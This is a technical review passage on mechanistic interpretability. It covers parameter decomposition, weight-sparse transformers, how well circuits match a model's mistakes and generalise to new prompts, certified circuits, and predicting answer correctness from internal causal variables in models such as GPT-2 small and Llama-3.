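A map that passes only the easier test can be badly wrong about an altered network. Given "< u , v", the full model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547. Layer 1 (counting from zero) is the first attention layer that matters here, and deleting the pieces through which it writes at that position reduces the probability to 0.015. If everything outside the researchers' map of the answer has already been deleted, the same change leaves the probability at about 1. With worst-case deletions outside the map instead, the probability is 0.021, close to the full model's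 0.015.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed the direction it wrote so that the model would continue with "o". The probability of "o" rose as intended, so a prediction about the weights came true, but the edit had some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a behaviour that looked easy to isolate.

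### What the pieces are like

Most of the attention pieces are spread across several heads. One pair, which directs attention to recent tokens, was important at nearly every position in the text. Removing its contribution weakened this attention in all the heads that had shown it strongly. In a circuit made of whole heads, this would appear as several heads doing similar things.

The number of pieces also seems to depend less on the researchers' choices than the number of features does. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), whereas transcoders used more features whenever they were allowed more. A stable total matters for measuring coverage, because mapping half the features means little if their number can always grow. The evidence comes from one language model, with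 similar observations on a smaller one and on toy networks.

VPD may not work as well on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They gave a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one text from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing.

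| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD learns from the model's final output, which may be many layers away from the matrix being decomposed. ASPD instead requires the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, and it ties each piece to a feature in the activations that must be active for the piece to be active. But unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the real weights, or the unused pieces to be removable in any combination. Its better scores therefore show that people could label its pieces more easily, but they don't show that the rest of the matrix is harmless. In Qwen-3-8B, deleting selected pieces was 6.7 times as specific to the intended feature as deleting random ones, yet the intended feature changed only about 5% as much as the others.

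Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, which appears to be the largest language model anyone had decomposed throughout its layers by late 2026. They found pieces inside several heads of the indirect object circuit. Deleting a single pair of pieces largely suppressed the attention pattern in one of the four heads that pass on the repeated name's position and identity. An earlier head contained a piece for "token following a name", although the task calls for something more specific, such as "token after John".

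### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so each part connects to only a few others. They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks in a sparse model and in an ordinary, dense one with a similar loss. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The same reduction would shrink ACDC's 402-edge circuit for the indirect object task to about 25 edges.

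Deleting the few nodes in a sparse circuit, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely damaged performance on the task. In GPT-2 small, however, backup heads compensated for most of the loss of the name mover heads. The tasks differ, but sparse models may have fewer backups, which would make the effect of a deletion easier to predict. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more edges, so the necessary size still depends on the accuracy one wants.

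The 16-fold figure compares models with a similar loss, so it does not reflect how much sparsity reduces capability. A network whose weights are mostly zero presumably has to be larger, or train for longer, to match a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports only "some language modeling capability" for such networks, so the main use of sparse models may be to explain ordinary ones.

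To link the two, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps, called bridges, translate each model's activations into the other's at a series of points. Training requires good text prediction along every route that switches between the models, such as two dense layers, then a sparse one, then another dense one. This should let researchers find a circuit in the sparse model and look for its counterpart in the dense one. As with transcoders, though, the two models could produce the same outputs through different steps.

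The 2026 follow-up examines single weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually. The share is far smaller in the dense models, where one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. Including zero weights would raise the sparse models' share, but those are trivial to explain, so the nonzero weights are the better test.

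### Connections that hardly ever matter

The simplest way to read the connection between two features from an ordinary network's weights is to measure the overlap between the direction in which the first feature writes and the direction that the second one reads. Most of these overlaps are accidental. Cao and colleagues used 6,144 pieces for each matrix in GPT-2 small, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so many of the directions have to overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.036, but there are about 38 million pairs of pieces between two matrices.

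Researchers call the result interference. Shi and colleagues describe it as reading one feature and also picking up others that overlap with it. Some interference is large but harmless. In the three-colour network, red and green overlap by −0.5, so the calculation that reads back green receives −0.5 whenever red appears. That calculation replaces negative values with zero, so red has no effect on green as long as the colours appear one at a time. Someone reading only the weights would still see a strong connection between red and green.

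To separate such connections from useful ones, Cao and colleagues weight them by how the pieces behave on real text:

weighted connection = average of (strength of the earlier piece × 1 if the later piece is active, otherwise 0) × overlap

Suppose that the earlier piece has a strength of 2 whenever it is active:

| Connection | Overlap | Both pieces active | Weighted connection | Effect when both are active |
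|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 token in 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 token in a million | 0.0000016 | 1.6 |

A is more than 6,000 times stronger than B after the weighting, although B looks stronger in the weights. Cao and colleagues use these figures to rank candidate connections, then check some of them by editing the weights. Steering the network is another way to test them.

The weighting makes the map readable, but it also ties the map to the text on which researchers measured the features, which studying weights was partly meant to avoid. A connection that is negligible on that text may matter on other text. Even on the same text, B adds 1.6 on the one token in a million where it acts, more than A ever adds. If the model's margin on that token is 1, B is enough to change the answer.

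Interference also complicates VPD's worst-case test, because the search can combine many stray effects into a large change. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't think a useful map has to stay accurate under every possible deletion. They would leave out parts whose influence shows up only when someone deletes a very specific set of pieces on a very specific input. Leaving those parts out seems reasonable for predicting ordinary answers, but much riskier for predicting rare failures.

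## Testing the map on new prompts

To find out whether the parts left out of a map matter, researchers have to try the map on prompts they did not use to build it. Most such tests check whether a circuit can still do the task. Zhang and colleagues instead check whether it gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong.

### Comparing the circuit with the model

Their procedure has six steps:

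1. Set some prompts aside before searching for the circuit.
2. Run the full model on these test prompts and record which candidate answer it chooses.
3. Split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and keep this split for every circuit.
4. Run the circuit on each prompt with the rest of the network ablated, and compare its choice with the model's choice rather than with the correct answer.
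5. Calculate the share of matches in each group. The two results are the circuit's correct agreement and its error agreement.
6. Repeat this for several circuit sizes and kinds of ablation, and report the two groups separately, with the number of prompts in each.

Error agreement counts only cases where the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model. With two candidate answers, only one wrong answer is possible, but with 14, a circuit can fail to match the model's mistake by answering correctly or by making a different mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting these two cases separately.

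The test needs a model that makes enough mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out the war sentences, which GPT-2 small always completes with a valid year, and two benchmark tasks on which the model made only seven and five mistakes. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for circuits in a transformer that writes a formula to fit a table of numbers. They deliberately kept only formulas that the model had reconstructed correctly, so that any failure would come from the ablation, and used 100 per target operator for discovery and evaluation and 400 to test whether the circuits generalised. This is a sensible way to isolate a circuit, but the model reconstructs only 61.3% of formulas without constants, and the test can't show whether the circuits predict what the model writes when it gets the formula wrong.

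### Four circuits and 884 mistakes

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. The table shows how often four circuits matched its choices when averages replaced everything outside each circuit. The last column combines the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong in their true proportions.

| Method of prediction | Correct agreement | Error agreement | All prompts |
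|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit found by hand (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC (402 edges) | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning (256–268 edges) | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always naming the correct person | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

For the hand-made circuit, the last column is

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%

All four circuits therefore predict the model's choices slightly less well than you would by assuming that the model is always right. GPT-2 small's 884 mistakes make up less than 1% of its answers, so a circuit loses more accuracy by failing to match one in a hundred of the model's correct answers than by failing to match every mistake.

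The hand-made circuit is still a fairly good account of how GPT-2 small can do the task, but it does not reliably predict when the model fails. Its wrong answers do carry some information about the model's mistakes. In a separate test on 26,000 prompts, the circuit gave the wrong name about 200 times, and GPT-2 small was also wrong on 32 of those prompts. That is 16%, compared with the model's error rate of 0.9% across all prompts. But the circuit missed the other 193 of the model's 225 mistakes.

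The choice of replacement values changes these figures, as it did for faithfulness. With activations from a single counterfactual prompt, the hand-made circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%, so it is worse overall. With trained constants, the EAP-IG circuit reaches 99.8% correct agreement and 44.0% error agreement. Its agreement across all prompts is about 99.3%, slightly higher than the answer key's, but the circuit contains a fifth of the network's edges.

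The model got only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts wrong, so there were few mistakes for the automated circuits to match, even though all three methods select circuits that match the model's output and never use the correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave such prompts half of the total weight in a further ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the full test set, the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's mistakes and about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers.

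### Are the mistakes just close calls?

The circuits may miss these mistakes simply because the model's margin, the gap between its top two candidates, is small when it makes them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a correct answer with a margin within 0.1 of each mistake's, and found one for 805 of the 884 mistakes.

Small margins explain little of the hand-made circuit's failure. On the paired prompts, its correct agreement is still 94.9% and its error agreement is 14.8%. Because there are only two candidates, the circuit names the correct person on 95% of these prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and on 85% of those it gets wrong. The circuit's answer is therefore a weak guide to which name the model will choose when the margin is small. The EAP-IG circuit is more informative, with corresponding figures of 82% and 58%.

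On a benchmark of science questions, small margins can explain the whole difference between agreement on correct answers and agreement on mistakes. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B matches 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its mistakes, but only 46.7% of the correct answers paired with mistakes. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, however, a gap of 15 to 21 percentage points remains after the pairing, for circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges.

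### Models that make more mistakes

An answer key is a weaker baseline when the model is often wrong. The small model that completes Python documentation names the wrong argument on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts, and Gemma-2 2B gets 237 of 586 harder science questions wrong. The table again combines both groups in their true proportions.

| Task and circuit | Replacement | Correct agreement | Error agreement | All prompts | Answer key |
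|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, by hand (8 heads) | average | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| Python, EAP-IG (500 edges) | average | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Python, EAP-IG (500 edges) | trained constant | 89.9% | 60.0% | 79.3% | 64.6% |
| Science, EAP-IG (1% of edges) | single prompt | 80.3% | 54.4% | 69.8% | 59.6% |

Two of these results are well above the answer key, so partial circuits can predict a model's individual answers better than a rule that ignores the model. The Python result is more impressive because the circuit has to pick the same wrong argument out of 13. With averages, the Python circuit matches a slightly larger share of the model's mistakes than of its correct answers, although it misses about a third of both.

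Gemma got 38% of the science questions wrong during discovery, yet the resulting circuit matches far more of Gemma's correct answers than of its mistakes. A shortage of mistakes during discovery is therefore not the only problem.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for components missing from the hand-made circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one kind of position in the text. The search favoured higher error agreement and fewer additions, and penalised any drop in correct agreement of more than half a percentage point. It selected 63 additions to the original 26 nodes. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

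Two comparisons suggest that the search found something specific. Adding random nodes with the same structure gave error agreements between 17% and 41%, with a median of 29%. The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and added a fixed bonus to the repeated name's score. When they set the bonus to lower correct agreement to the same 98.93%, error agreement reached only 20.4%. The improvement was smaller but persisted (from 40.9% to 60.9%) when they replaced the averages with activations from single prompts.

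The repaired circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's mistakes than the original circuit, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. It agrees with the model on 98.7% of all prompts, still less than the answer key, which agrees on 99.1%. But when the repaired circuit gives the wrong name, the model also gives the wrong name in 38% of cases, up from 16% for the original. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search had allowed.

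Reproducing most of the mistakes took more than three times as many nodes as reproducing the correct answers, but the 89 nodes are still only 2.5% of the 3,600 that the search covered. The count again excludes the MLP layers, which kept running throughout.

Some of the original heads produce the mistakes themselves once they receive the missing information. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model prefers "Courtney" to the correct name, "Sara". Heads outside the original circuit pass information about the object, here the bone, to the four heads that signal which name is repeated. This changes their signal, so the name movers attend more to the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues copied only the changed signal into the original circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered mistakes. When they instead replaced the object with "snack" in the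 added heads' input, the repaired circuit gave the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases.

A second route starts with five heads in the first layer, which change how the network represents the correct name before the name movers attend to it. Copying that change into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the mistakes. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters. Someone who knew only the rule "discard the name that occurs twice" would have no reason to check whether the object matters.

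### Repeating the other name

All these test prompts came from the templates that Zhang and colleagues had used to find the circuits. A harder test uses a different kind of prompt. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early warning that an explanation can look faithful on the data used to find it and fail to generalise, according to the summary in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

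Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a striking example in the hand-made indirect object circuit. They added a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", after the opening clause, so that "Mary" occurs twice as well as "John". Discarding the repeated name then leaves nobody. In a further version "Mary" occurs three times. They ran 200 prompts of each kind:

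| Occurrences of the correct name | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model's confidence in the correct name falls as that name recurs, while the circuit's does not. In the last row, the odds on the correct name are about 24 to 1 for the circuit and little more than 3 to 1 for the model.

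The cause is the ablation. On the original prompts only the giver's name recurs, so in the circuit the heads that detect repetition receive their input only from that name's second occurrence, and averages replace everything else. On the new prompts the circuit can therefore detect that "John" recurs but not that "Mary" does, which happens to produce the correct answer. In the full model, one of the heads that pass on the repeated name divides its attention between the two names.

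When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same heads, plus some connections from the extra names. The edges overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% for the second row and 85% for the third. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. It does identify the heads involved, but its forecast of the margin is wrong by a factor of 2.6 on prompts that differ from the originals by two short sentences.

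### Different words, different circuits

A circuit can also change when the kind of prompt stays the same and only the words differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task that does not depend on the meaning of words. The model sees five random words, then a sixth, then ten others, and then the first five again. It has to write the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits.

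The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either one. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different bands and only 0.385 between circuits from different samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles common and rare words differently. Only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

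The differences in edges had little effect on accuracy. A circuit from one sample did as well, to within 2%, on another sample from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues then started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those unique to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others. If the edges were specialised for that band, the other bands should have gained much less. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest.

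The researchers call this "phantom specialization". As with an OR gate, ACDC keeps one of several routes that do the same job, and small differences between samples can determine which one. Interchange interventions, which don't rely on the circuits, support this explanation. In all but the smallest model, copying the activations at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Copying worked equally well within and between bands.

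To check that their test could detect different mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. In these six models, the circuits for copying and recall overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated samples of the same rule, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

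The main result has exceptions. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words keep more edges. Circuits for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, also worked across word-frequency bands but did not show this asymmetry.

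Circuits with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. In all but the smallest model, two circuits agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 78–93% of prompts. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, as in the largest model, would still agree on 79% of prompts, and two that are each right 96% of the time, as in the 410-million-weight model, would agree on 92%. The circuits may therefore fail on mostly different prompts. Any of them can be used to predict average accuracy, but they may give different forecasts for a particular prompt.

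### Variants of the same task

Changing the structure of the prompts has more effect. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a faithful circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms. They took addition problems and prompts that say which box holds which object and then ask for the contents of one box, and used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B. The scores are faithfulness on each task:

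| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither. The score does not show that two mechanisms are present. If a researcher's prompts for a supposedly single task contained such a mixture, the usual search would return one circuit and hide the difference.

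Rai and colleagues then looked for such mixtures within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example indirect object prompts with three people instead of two, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts would explain. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

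| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

None of the seven indirect object pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. Some failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The further apart two objects were in the list, the less their circuits overlapped and the worse they transferred. Other failures may be small, because the criterion counts any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure.

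### Several mechanisms, or one drawn differently

When two searches find different circuits, the network may be using different mechanisms, or the searches may have represented the same mechanism differently. The two studies give some support to opposite explanations, but they changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence pattern fixed and changed how common the words were. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the grammar, or the position of the relevant object, any of which could plausibly require a different computation. Their circuits always transferred in both directions on repeated sequences, the task most like the copying task.

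Circuit overlap is a poor way to decide between the two explanations. In Rai and colleagues' study, pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped less than either, at 0.37, although they largely did the same job. The exact figures aren't comparable because the models and search methods differ, but a low overlap doesn't imply separate mechanisms.

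The reverse inference is also unsafe. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which the same head in the indirect object circuit kept its general role but carried different signals for different prompt templates. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who checked every possible circuit in some tiny networks and found many that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, which means there was no single correct circuit to find.

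Transfer is better evidence, and failure to transfer in both directions is the best evidence that two variants use separate mechanisms. Only seven of the 136 pairs fail in both directions. The 86 pairs that transfer in only one direction are ambiguous, since one variant might use everything the other does and something more. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute their asymmetry to a difference in circuit size, but that can't be the cause here, because all of these circuits had 5% of the edges. However, Rai and colleagues measured the noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't show how much a circuit would change if they repeated the search on other prompts from the same variant. Repeating the search would help to show whether the smaller failures are more than noise.

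How much mapping a forecast needs depends on whether different maps show the same mechanism or several. If they show the same one, researchers can run the search several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. If they show several, researchers need a map of each mechanism and a way to tell which one the network will use on a new prompt.

Rai and colleagues tried to find the groups automatically by clustering prompts by which edges seemed to matter for each. In all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. Circuits built from the clusters showed a clear division of labour in four of these cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Circuits built from random groups showed one in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues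 leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a forecast would depend on.

### Circuits that survive changes to the sample

Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee that a circuit does not depend on a few particular examples. They delete each discovery prompt at random with probability p, search for a circuit using whatever is left, and do this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if it appears in more than a set share of the searches, τ, after allowing for sampling error. The resulting circuit is certain, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

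r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the division gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. At the same threshold, deleting 99% of the examples each time would extend it to 59 changed examples, the largest value that Anani and colleagues report. Deleting so many requires a large set of prompts, because each search uses only those that remain.

Dropping the unstable edges made the circuits smaller. On indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, an ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30% of the edges to reach its best accuracy, and a certified one needed 12.9%. On a shifted set of such prompts, they needed 80% and 48.7%, so the fraction of a network one needs depends on the prompts.

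But the guarantee covers the circuit's edges, not its agreement with the model on new prompts. Anani and colleagues measured their circuits' accuracy, which was higher than the model's on shifted data. On a harder version of the indirect object task, the full model was right on 79% of the shifted prompts and the certified circuit on 91%, so the two disagreed on at least 12% of them.

Their image classifiers are a more extreme case. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so their answers differed on at least 87% of the images. Each circuit keeps only the parts that matter for one class of image, which probably removes the competing evidence that led the full model to wrong answers. The circuits may be useful for finding what the network associates with a crocodile, but they would be very poor at predicting how it will classify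 a difficult photograph of one.

### Worst cases and statistical tests

Testing a claim that a circuit always agrees with the model requires searching for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the search showed that the indirect object circuit fails systematically on some kinds of ordinary input. By the figures above, the hand-made circuit and GPT-2 small choose different names on about 1,245 of 100,000 prompts, so such failures are not very rare. A search of this kind can refute the claim, but if it finds no disagreement, a prompt that causes one may still exist outside the set searched.

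*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses statistical tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, these check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

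How much a statistical test shows depends on what it compares the circuit with. Each of the 75 copying circuits was more accurate than all of 100 random circuits with the same number of edges. A circuit no better than a random one would have about a 1 in 101 chance of beating all 100, so the result is significant. But random edges seldom form a working path through a network, so nearly any circuit that does the task would pass this test. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing their 63 additions with random additions to a circuit that already worked.

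*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) comes closest to a worst-case guarantee of agreement. According to Anani and colleagues, it uses software that verifies neural networks to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful for every sufficiently small change to an input. This is much closer to what a forecast needs than a guarantee about the circuit's edges. However, exact verification takes so much computation that it has worked only for small networks and simple image collections, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. The proof also relies on inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, as the brightness of a pixel can but the words of a prompt cannot.

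## Predicting from a few internal variables

To predict one narrow thing, such as whether an answer is right, researchers can try reading a single internal variable while the whole network runs. This requires a much smaller map than a circuit, which has to produce the answer with the rest of the network ablated and whose edges can change with the wording of the prompts. The rest of the network stays unexplained, but the value they read already includes whatever it contributes to the variable.

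In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights. They started with an algorithm the model plausibly follows, found where the network stores the algorithm's key variables, and checked whether those variables still control the answer on a new prompt.

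### Finding a variable in the network

One of their tasks asks whether a price falls within a range, for example whether an item at $6.00 costs between $3.00 and $9.00. The proposed algorithm, which comes from earlier work on a model called Alpaca, makes two checks:

lower check: is the item's price above the lower bound?

upper check: is the item's price below the upper bound?

answer: "yes" if both checks pass, otherwise "no"

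The next step is to find the checks in the activations. An ordinary interchange intervention copies a whole activation from one run into another, along with everything else stored there. Distributed alignment search copies only the part that lies along a few directions, and it learns which directions to use:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly, a base and a source. Work out from the algorithm what the base answer would be if the lower check had the source's result.
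2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the same point in each run.
3. Run the base prompt again, replacing the part of its activation that lies along the chosen directions with the source's part.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make the expected answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the activation has only two numbers, (1, 2) for the base and (4, 3) for the source, and the search is testing the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's strength along it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source's is 4.8. Adding the difference of 2.6 along that direction turns the base activation into (2.56, 4.08). Its strength now matches the source's 4.8, and anything stored at right angles to the direction stays the same. This works even when no single neuron corresponds to the variable.

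Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 pairs. Their measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs that give the expected answer after the intervention. In the price task, they found both checks at the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was around layers 8 to 10 of 32, and the upper check was around layers 11 and 12. If the lower check fails, the model seems to answer "no" without using the upper one.

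### Checking whether the variable still controls the answer

On a new prompt, the network might not compute the lower check clearly, and the answer might then depend on something else. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests for this. Let V be the variable's value on the new prompt, Y the answer, and B the background, meaning everything else in the activation. One run shows the effect of V together with a single background. To separate them, Huang and colleagues copy V into runs on many prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, each with its own background, and average the results:

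P(Y | V) = average over backgrounds B of P(Y | V, B)

Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item at £6.00 costs between £3.00 and £9.00, and the model says "yes". Its lower check should have passed. Copying that check into three known prompts should then have these effects:

| Known prompt | Lower check | Upper check | Original answer | Expected answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 item, range $7 to $12 | fails | passes | no | yes |
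| $4 item, range $2 to $8 | passes | passes | yes | yes |
| $10 item, range $2 to $8 | passes | fails | no | no |

If all three runs give the expected answer, the score is 1. If the first run still outputs "no", the score is 2/3, and the answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong. The upper check is then scored the same way, but because of the shortcut, only known prompts whose lower check passes are informative.

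Knowing which answer to expect requires knowing what value V should have. Huang and colleagues infer this value either by applying the algorithm to the new prompt or from the model's answer. With the algorithm, they could also calculate the correct answer directly. Relying on the model's answer could miss a variable with a clear but wrong value. The method should therefore be best at catching mistakes in which the variable is weak or ambiguous.

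Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the extra runs. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the variable's possible values apart, using only the directions that store it. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. For a check that either passes or fails, the score is 0.97 if the classifier gives "passes" a 97% probability, and 0.55 if it gives "passes" 55%. A low score can mean that the activation lies between two values or that it is unlike any value in the training data.

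### How to score a forecast of success

Huang and colleagues compare methods by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83.

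AUC-ROC is a fairer measure than agreement across all prompts, because a rule that always predicts success scores only 0.5 however accurate the model is. But it can make a method look more useful than it is when mistakes are rare. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is typical of an AUC-ROC of about 0.88. If the model is right 91% of the time, 1,000 prompts produce 72 correct flags and 182 false alarms, so only 28% of the flagged answers are wrong.

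### Familiar and changed prompts

Huang and colleagues used five tasks:

- judging whether a price is within a range
- naming the person who appears once in a sentence, the indirect object task with an added instruction
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

They compared their methods with two common baselines. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other is a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each task, they tested every method on familiar prompts and on two kinds of changed prompts, which lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each cell below gives the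 AUC-ROC on familiar prompts and then on changed ones.

| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Country of a city, examples all from Suriname | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
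| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, reworded instruction | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

On familiar prompts, the correctness probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. It did much worse on most of the changed prompts, presumably because it had learned cues that correlated with success only in the original wording. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC-ROC on changed prompts was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable, so finding the right variable was not enough by itself to predict well.

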